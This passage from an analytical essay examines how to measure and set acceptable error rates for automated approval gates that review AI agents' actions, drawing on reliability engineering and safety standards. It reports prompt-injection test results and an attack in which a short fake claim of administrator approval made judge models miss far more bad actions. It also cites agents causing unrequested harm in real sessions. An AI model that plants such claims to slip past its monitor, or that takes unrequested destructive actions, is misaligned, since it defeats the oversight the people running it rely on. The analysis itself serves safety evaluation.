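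Because the attacks were unseen, this is better evidence of improvement than another run on the original 52 actions would have been. But the attacks were more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes, and Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for real traffic. In its August announcement, Anthropic does not report how the newer classifier performs on the 52 real cases. It reports the 89% catch rate on the planted commands in the study of paid testers, but those commands were obvious by design.

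A second company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injections with 72 scenarios and ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models that ran in auto mode. This is very weak evidence that the gate works, because the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks without it. The average success rate without auto mode was only 0.09%, or less than one success in 720 attempts.

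The Codex results are more informative about a gate's contribution. Attacks on the model GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts when Codex had full access to the computer, and in 5.83% with Auto-review and the sandbox. Together, these two protections prevented about 70% of the successes, compared with the 99.3% catch rate in OpenAI's own injection test. The two tests used different attacks and measured different things, since an attack can succeed without making a request that the reviewer would see. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, commissioned the Codex test, which used the July version of Auto-review.

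### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic compared production sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of auto mode sessions and 6.3% of manually approved ones. These rates come closer than results from artificial cases to measuring how often a gate lets harm through in ordinary use. A model graded harm from 0 to 10, and 7 or more counted as serious. Deleting rows from a production database is an example of a 7. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

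The sessions came from May and June 2026, from accounts that had agreed to share data, and Anthropic's safety system had already flagged all of them. The percentages are therefore shares of flagged sessions, not of a random sample, and they depend on how readily the system flags sessions in each mode.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that manual mode and auto mode each have 10,000 sessions, 10 of which involve serious harm. If the safety system flags 159 manual sessions, including all 10 harmful ones, the rate of serious harm among flagged sessions is 6.3%. If it flags 417 auto mode sessions, again including all 10, the rate is 2.4%. The gate would then appear to reduce serious harm by more than half, even though the two modes were equally harmful. Differences in flagging could also make the reported benefit smaller than the real one. Anthropic does not report how often the system flagged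 sessions in each mode, or how many sessions it graded.

A random sample of all sessions would avoid this problem, though it would have to be large if serious harm is as rare as in the example. It would not remove the effect of users choosing their own mode. That would require assigning modes to users at random.

### No probabilities to check

Anthropic reports false blocks and misses, and OpenAI reports approvals and catches, but neither company's published results include a reliability diagram or calibrated probabilities. Each result describes one operating point on one sample, so it cannot show whether the gate is calibrated or how it would perform at a different tolerance.

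Both gates also express caution through a prompt, from which it is hard to infer a tolerance. Auto mode's first stage is instructed to err on the side of blocking, which could correspond to a tolerance of 1% for one type of action and 20% for another. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) tested a related difficulty with four language models that review code. They used 720 proposed changes, half of which failed an automated test, and asked for both a probability of failure and a decision. In one prompt, they told the model that the two kinds of error were equally bad. In the other, they told it that accepting a failing change was ten times worse than rejecting a passing one, and gave the corresponding threshold, about 9.1%.

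The costs should have changed only the decision, but the probabilities moved by an average of 14 to 17 percentage points. Much of that was ordinary variation between calls, since identical prompts produced movements only 2 to 7 points smaller. For one of the four models, that difference could have been chance. In one set of cases, another model reported the threshold as its probability 37 times out of 80. These forecasts were too unstable to support a tolerance of 0.5%.

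When a wrong approval counted ten times as much as a wrong rejection, the models' own decisions were worse than rejecting every change. Their loss was between 1.4 and 3.7 per pair of changes, compared with 1 for rejecting both. Kudum and colleagues then took the probabilities from the prompt that weighted both errors equally and applied the 9.1% threshold in ordinary code. The loss fell to between 1.0 and 1.1, mostly because this gate accepted at most 2.25% of the changes. Separating the forecast from the decision prevented many wrong approvals, but the forecasts still did not distinguish good changes from bad ones well enough to approve the good ones safely.

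Some companies use a separate score. Meta's RADAR automatically merges low-risk code changes after safety checks, a risk score and a review by a language model, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). A developer can at least test the calibration of such a score on past changes.

Anthropic could try something similar with auto mode's first stage. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so the stage could record both its answer and the probability it gave to "yes, block". Careful reviewers could then judge random samples of actions from each range of that probability, with extra samples from the lowest range, where the gate allows actions without further reasoning. The probabilities might be badly calibrated, but comparing them with the reviewers' verdicts would show by how much, and whether any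 threshold separates the actions users authorized from those they did not.

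## What error rates can be defended, and for which actions

A miss rate of 10% can be perfectly acceptable for one kind of action and reckless for another. To tell which, a developer can decide how much harm would be tolerable, the *harm budget*, and work back from it to a miss rate. If an agent proposes *N* actions, then

bad actions allowed = *N* × base rate × miss rate.

Suppose a company's agents propose a million actions a day, and one in 10,000 is bad. That makes 100 bad actions a day, and a gate with a 10% miss rate allows 10 of them.

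### Ten bad actions a day

If all the actions are edits to files under version control, and someone needs 15 minutes to find and undo each bad edit, fixing the 10 misses takes two and a half hours a day. A company that runs a million agent actions a day can probably accept that. A stricter gate might waste more time than it saves. If it raised the false-block rate by one percentage point, it would delay about 10,000 more acceptable edits a day, and at five seconds each those delays would add up to about 14 hours.

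If the actions are irreversible deletions, missing 10 of 100 bad ones a day means 3,650 permanent losses a year. A company that accepts one such loss a year needs a miss rate of at most 1 in 36,500, or about 0.003%. To show this with 95% confidence, the company would have to test the gate on about 109,000 bad deletions without a single miss.

Few agents need to make a million irreversible deletions a day. At 1,000 a day and the same base rate, about 37 a year would be bad, and a miss rate of 2.7% would keep the losses to one a year. But the developer has to measure the base rate for deletions separately. If one deletion in 100 is bad, the required miss rate falls to 0.03%.

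Calibration cannot replace a harm budget, because it limits only the share of bad actions. In the million-action example, a gate that allowed everything would meet a 0.5% tolerance and still let through 100 bad actions a day.

### No worse than a person, or no worse than a fixed rate

The gate can be held to a *relative* standard, which requires it to do no worse than the people whose approval it replaces, or to an *absolute* standard, which sets a maximum rate of harm regardless of who makes the decisions.

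The relative standard is useful because it compares real alternatives. If a gate misses fewer bad actions than the people who would otherwise click through the prompts, rejecting it for falling short of an ideal leaves the less safe option in place. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the example of robotic surgery, where surgeons make enough mistakes that even a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk. Anthropic used a relative standard when it made auto mode the default, asking whether the gate was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. Auto mode easily met that standard when compared with the paid testers.

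Whether a gate's error rate is acceptable depends on which reviewers it is compared with. Those testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands, while the people in Yan's experiment missed about 40% of the actions that went too far. A gate that misses half of bad actions would pass if compared with the testers and fail if compared with the people in Yan's experiment. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. Those users had no review to replace, so any gate that sometimes blocks a bad action would be an improvement.

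"No worse than before" can also be ambiguous, as Littlewood and Strigini point out. A new alarm system changes the rates of both false and missed alarms, and its effect on safety also depends on its display and the operators' training. The comparison is easy only if the new system behaves almost exactly like the old one. Auto mode behaves differently from the testers, blocking 800 commands they approved and allowing 6 they blocked. Counting these disagreements heavily favours auto mode, but treats all the commands as equally harmful.

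An absolute standard protects the people who bear the harm. A customer whose records are deleted is no better off if a tired reviewer would have approved the deletion too. Some industries already use absolute standards. Civil aviation requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for certain systems. Littlewood and Strigini note that this still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. According to Lundteigen's university text *Functional Safety* (2026), the offshore oil industry often tolerates the loss of a main safety function, such as the escape routes, at most once in 10,000 years. But someone has to choose the number, and a very strict one can rule out a gate that would have reduced harm.

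A fast gate can pass the relative standard but fail the absolute one because it lets agents take more actions. Suppose people review 10,000 actions a day, of which one is bad, and they miss 86% of bad actions. On average, they let through 0.86 bad actions a day. A gate with an 11% miss rate replaces them, and because the agents no longer wait for approval, the number of actions rises to a million a day, of which 100 are bad. The gate lets through 11 bad actions a day, about 13 times as many as the people did, although its miss rate is only about an eighth of theirs.

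With these miss rates, total harm rises only if the number of actions grows almost eightfold. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its business plans complete only about 25% more code changes, though the number of individual actions may have grown faster. But the gate can fail the absolute standard even without any growth. If people had already been reviewing a million irreversible deletions a day, the gate would reduce losses from 86 a day to 11, which is still about 4,000 times a budget of one loss a year.

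The British safety law principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" offers a way to combine the two standards. Lundteigen describes its three regions. Above an upper limit, the risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits. Below a lower limit, the operator doesn't have to reduce it further. In between, the operator must keep reducing it until the next measure would cost grossly more than it is worth. For a gate, the upper limit would be an absolute ceiling on irreversible harm, and the cost-loss rule would apply below it. If a gate does better than the reviewers but still exceeds the ceiling, neither the gate nor the reviewers should authorize such actions in that volume.

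### The failure bands of IEC 61508

Engineers who build emergency shutdown systems have worked with explicit failure rates for decades. The standard IEC 61508 defines four *safety integrity levels* for safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. A *demand* is an occasion when the function has to act. For a gate, a demand is a proposed bad action, and the probability of failure on demand is the miss rate.

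| Level | Probability of failure on demand, for rare demands | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent demands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to under 10% | 10⁻⁶ to under 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.1% to under 1% | 10⁻⁷ to under 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.01% to under 0.1% | 10⁻⁸ to under 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.001% to under 0.01% | 10⁻⁹ to under 10⁻⁸ |

Even the weakest level requires a failure probability under 10%, so a gate that misses exactly 10% of bad actions falls just short.

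That comparison makes the gate look better than it should, because the middle column applies only when demands come about once a year or less. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) gives a home smoke alarm as an example. The company's gate receives 100 demands a day, so the last column applies. Ten misses a day is 0.42 an hour, more than 40,000 times the limit for level 1.

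Counting each agent separately may be fairer, because the standard's limits apply to single safety functions, not whole fleets. If 10,000 agents share the million actions equally, each gets a bad action past the gate about once every 1,000 days. That is about 4 × 10⁻⁵ bad actions per hour, still four times the limit. A miss rate below 2.4% would meet the limit.

The analogy is limited, partly because a pressure valve has a written specification, while whether an action is bad depends on someone's judgment. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which is still current, does not permit artificial intelligence in safety functions. Lundteigen explains that training data specify a learned system's behaviour only implicitly, and that nobody can review the system as they would review conventional code. A 2024 technical report from the standards bodies ISO and IEC identifies possible ways forward. Each level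 in IEC 61508 also imposes requirements on design, tools and working procedures, so a measured miss rate of 5% would not be enough to put a gate at level 1.

Unlike the valve, a gate may also face demands from someone trying to find and exploit its weaknesses. Ray took the text that judges read and added a 16-token claim that an administrator had already approved the action. With the threshold fixed, this raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges.

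The basic arithmetic does carry over. Lundteigen calculates the rate of hazardous events as the demand rate times the probability of failure, which is the harm-budget formula. When engineers add up a plant's protections, they credit an ordinary control system that wasn't built to the standard with at most a tenfold reduction in risk. A developer could treat a learned gate the same way, assuming a miss rate of at least 10% until there is strong evidence for a lower one.

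### What a perfect test record can show

Littlewood and Strigini asked how much a perfect record reveals about a program. If it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is one half. Similarly, if every miss rate was equally likely at the start, a gate that has caught *n* bad actions in a row has a chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *k* + 1) of catching the next *k*. The first example has 36,500 bad deletions a year, so after 1,000 catches in a row, the gate's chance of catching all of the next year's is under 3%.

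Past success with the same method adds only limited confidence. If a developer's previous five gates all met their targets, the same kind of calculation gives the sixth a 6/7 (86%) chance of meeting its own. That figure assumes the new gate and its work closely resemble the earlier ones.

In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testers would have to wait for the first failure of software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The expected wait is more than a million years with one copy under test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

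They noted one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process each one quickly in a test. An approval gate partly fits this description. The strict target requires 109,000 bad deletions, which would take three years to arrive in normal use. A developer who already had them could run them through the gate in about 30 hours, at one second each.

The hard part is obtaining the cases and labelling them correctly. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) looks back on the debate and describes a similar shift in software testing. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and the main doubts became whether testers could trust the simulation and the *test oracle*, the means of telling right answers from wrong ones.

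For a gate, the oracle is a group of human reviewers. Suppose the reviewers who label the test set work too quickly and overlook one bad action in 1,000, and the gate misses the same ones. Those actions are not labelled as bad, so the gate gets a perfect score. Its true miss rate is 0.1%, about 36 times the limit for the deletions, and a larger test set labelled the same way would not reveal the problem.

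*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 recognizes how hard it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability by statistical testing. Under British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s, engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini later objected to readers who treated such figures as a universal limit, because what testers can show depends on the system and the evidence available.

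### What other safeguards contribute

Littlewood and Strigini also discuss another option, which is to design the surroundings so that the software doesn't need to be so dependable. A gate with a 10% miss rate allows 3,650 of the 36,500 bad deletions a year. If the storage system keeps deleted data for 30 days, and people notice and recover 99.9% of the losses in time, between three and four a year are permanent. If a fixed rule also stops nine-tenths of the bad deletions before they reach the gate, the figure falls to about one every three years. With both safeguards, the gate could miss 27% of the bad deletions that reach it and still meet the budget of one permanent loss a year.

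Engineers multiply failure probabilities in the same way. In an example from Lundteigen, the pressure in a tank rises dangerously once a year. The electronic shutdown fails once in 100 demands and the mechanical relief valve once in 10, so they fail together about once in 1,000 years.

Undo helps because it makes irreversible actions reversible without anyone having to predict which actions are bad. It works only if someone notices the loss in time and the agent cannot delete the backups. A sandbox also limits damage, but only until the agent is permitted to act outside it.

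Fixed prohibitions can provide guarantees that a learned gate cannot. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) argues that learned guardrails only make violations less likely, and recommends symbolic rules, which ordinary code can enforce, for businesses that need certainty. Ray uses the example of an assistant that handles email and payments to show where such rules stop working. Code can enforce a daily limit on payments to each recipient, or stop all messages once the user has revoked access. But to enforce a ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients, it needs a way to recognize personal data, which is usually a fallible model.

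Auto mode's ban on leaking data has the same weakness. It prevents mistakes about whether the user consented, but the classifier still has to recognize the leak.

Multiplying failure rates is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose the gate alone would miss 10 of each day's 100 bad deletions, and a fixed rule stops 90 of the 100. If the gate is equally likely to miss any of them, one bad deletion a day gets past both on average. But the 90 that the rule stops may all be obvious cases the gate would have caught anyway, in which case all 10 of the gate's misses still get through.

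Two learned judges are likely to miss the same bad actions. Ray gives bounds for a gate that blocks an action whenever any judge objects. If two judges each miss 10% of bad actions and wrongly block 5% of acceptable ones, the pair can miss anywhere from 0% to 10% and wrongly block from 5% to 10%. If their errors were independent, the pair would miss 1% of bad actions.

If two judges each miss 10% of bad actions, the share that both miss is probably much closer to 10% than to the 1% expected from independent errors, because some bad actions are hard for every judge. Suppose nine-tenths of bad actions are easy to catch and one-tenth are hard, and each judge misses 1% of the easy ones and 91% of the hard ones, which averages 10%. Even if the judges' errors are independent within each group, 8.3% of bad actions get past both. The second judge then catches about a sixth of the bad actions the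 first one misses, instead of nine-tenths.

Littlewood and Strigini describe this effect in programs that separate teams wrote for the same task. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 such programs on a million inputs and found many more simultaneous failures than would be expected if the programs failed independently.

Testing each safeguard separately cannot show how often they fail together. To show that two judges together miss at most 0.1% of bad actions, a developer has to test both on the same set of about 3,000 bad actions, as many as a single gate with that target would need. The developer can skip this joint test only with some other good reason to expect the safeguards to fail independently, such as a backup stored in an account that the agent cannot reach.

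### Why a miss rate needs a false-block rate

A miss rate means little without the false-block rate at the same setting, because any gate can reach any miss rate by blocking enough actions at random. Blocking 95% of all actions this way would miss about 5% of the bad ones. To catch every dangerous action among his 125 hard cases, Turan's guard had to flag nearly 100% of the safe ones. Ray gives an example of a target that limits both rates, with at most 5% of bad actions missed and at most 10% of acceptable actions wrongly blocked.

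The area under the ROC curve cannot replace such a target, as two invented predictors that only flag an action or leave it unflagged show. WIDE flags 95% of bad actions and 10% of acceptable ones. NARROW flags 85% of bad actions and no acceptable ones. Both have an area of 0.925. A gate that blocks whatever WIDE flags just meets Ray's target. To miss only 5% of bad actions, a gate using NARROW must also block two-thirds of the unflagged actions at random, and so blocks 67% of acceptable actions.

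| Predictor, blocking only flagged actions | Miss rate | False-block rate | Bad actions allowed per day | Acceptable actions blocked per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIDE | 5% | 10% | 5 | 99,990 |
| NARROW | 15% | 0% | 15 | 0 |

The daily figures are for a million actions, of which 100 are bad. WIDE prevents 10 more bad actions than NARROW but blocks almost 100,000 acceptable ones. It is the better choice only if a bad action causes more than 10,000 times as much loss as blocking an acceptable one. That could be true of irreversible deletions but not of ordinary file edits, so a gate that meets Ray's target can still be the wrong choice.

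The length of a task matters too. If a share *b* of actions is bad, the gate misses a share *m* of those, and all steps are independent, the chance that a task of *H* steps includes at least one allowed bad action is

1 − (1 − *bm*)^*H*.

If the gate approves 5% of bad actions (*m* = 5%) and one proposed action in 10,000 is bad, the chance that it approves at least one bad action in a 100-step task is 0.05%. If an attacker controls the agent and every proposed action is bad, that chance is 99.4%.

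Ray proposes that anyone who reports on a gate should state four things:

- the policy that the gate enforces and the information it can trust
- the operating point
- whether the agent can see that the gate blocked it, with runs that show how this changes its behaviour
- the cases used for calibration, why future cases should resemble them, and the margin allowed for attacks.

A harm budget also requires the expected number of actions and the base rate of bad ones, because the number of bad actions that get through depends on both.

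### Tolerances for four kinds of action

Anthropic's severity scale for real sessions runs from 0, for a fully reversible action such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for company-wide irreversible harm such as leaking all of a company's source code. The scale combines reversibility and severity, but an action that is hard to reverse isn't always severe. Nobody can unsend an email, yet most mistaken emails do little damage. An engineer can reverse a change that takes a service offline, but the outage may be very expensive.

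The table below treats each kind of action separately. It assumes 10,000 actions of each kind a day, of which one in 10,000 is bad, or 365 bad actions of each kind a year. Losses are in multiples of the loss from a stop.

| Kind of action | Loss from a bad action, and number accepted (value judgment) | Tolerance, and highest miss rate (arithmetic) | Evidence needed for 95% confidence (arithmetic) | May a learned gate decide alone? (value judgment) |
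|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, minor: editing a file under version control | 20 stops; 100 a year | 5%; 27% | 59 clean reviews; 10 catches in a row | Yes |
| Irreversible, minor: sending a routine email | 200 stops; 10 a year | 0.5%; 2.7% | 598 clean reviews; 108 catches in a row | Yes, with random audits |
| Reversible, severe: changing a live service | 2,000 stops; 1 a year | 0.05%; 0.27% | 5,990 clean reviews; 1,092 catches in a row | Only with another safeguard, such as automatic rollback |
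| Irreversible, severe: deleting the only copy of a database | 100,000 stops; 1 in 100 years | 0.001%; 0.003% | about 300,000 clean reviews; about 109,000 catches in a row | No |

The cost-loss rule sets the tolerance, and the harm budget sets the miss rate. Clean reviews are the evidence for the tolerance, and they should include actions that the gate only just allowed. Catches, which are bad actions that the gate stops in a test, are the evidence for the miss rate. The required numbers of clean reviews and catches are minimums that assume no errors. The 95% confidence level is a value judgment, and raising it to 99% would increase the evidence needed by about half.

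A gate needs both kinds of evidence. A gate that allowed every action would probably pass the clean reviews in the first two rows, because only 0.01% of actions are bad, but it would fail the other test on the first bad action.

For severe, irreversible actions, human review does not solve the problem by itself. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, but its own study shows that routine approval prompts can achieve little. Nobody could demonstrate a miss rate of 0.003% for a human reviewer either. It is better to make the action reversible, for example by requiring a backup first, or to forbid it. Any such actions that remain necessary should be rare enough for someone to examine each one without hurry and with full information about its effects.

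### Whether such numbers give false authority

A required miss rate of 0.003% depends on a guessed base rate and a chosen budget, so it is less precise than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini report that some practitioners they respect refuse to assign probabilities to design faults, because they think doing so wastes resources and tempts people to delude themselves. They reply that any argument over which safety practices work better is an argument about how often accidents will happen, so it needs probabilities anyway. That is a good reason to keep using probabilities, but it does not make a guessed base rate more reliable.

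A developer can vary the guesses to see whether they change the decision. Suppose the base rate in the million-action example could be ten times higher or lower than one in 10,000. A gate with a 10% miss rate would then allow between 1 and 100 bad actions a day. For irreversible deletions, that is at least 365 losses a year against a budget of one, so the gate is unacceptable across that whole range. For the live service in the table, the same uncertainty means the highest acceptable miss rate could be anywhere from 0.03% to 2.7%. A gate with a 1% miss rate might pass or fail, so the developer should measure the base rate before deciding, or assume the worst case.

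The calculation should also include doubts about the test itself. Littlewood and Strigini suggest a conservative approach: assume that the system fails whenever an assumption behind the estimate is false. Suppose a test supports a miss rate of 0.1% if its cases resemble real ones, and the developer is 98% sure that they do. In the worst case, the gate misses everything in the remaining 2%, so the lowest miss rate the developer can defend is about 2.1%. A test ten times as large would reduce this only to about 2.0%, so checking whether the test cases are realistic would be more useful.

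Value judgments need to be equally visible. Turan assumes that allowing an action that should be blocked is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, states that he chose this ratio, and warns that a lower one would change which threshold looks best. Someone who disagrees can substitute another ratio and recalculate. A gate designed without such numbers still involves a value judgment, because every gate in use lets some bad actions through, whether or not anyone has decided how many are acceptable.
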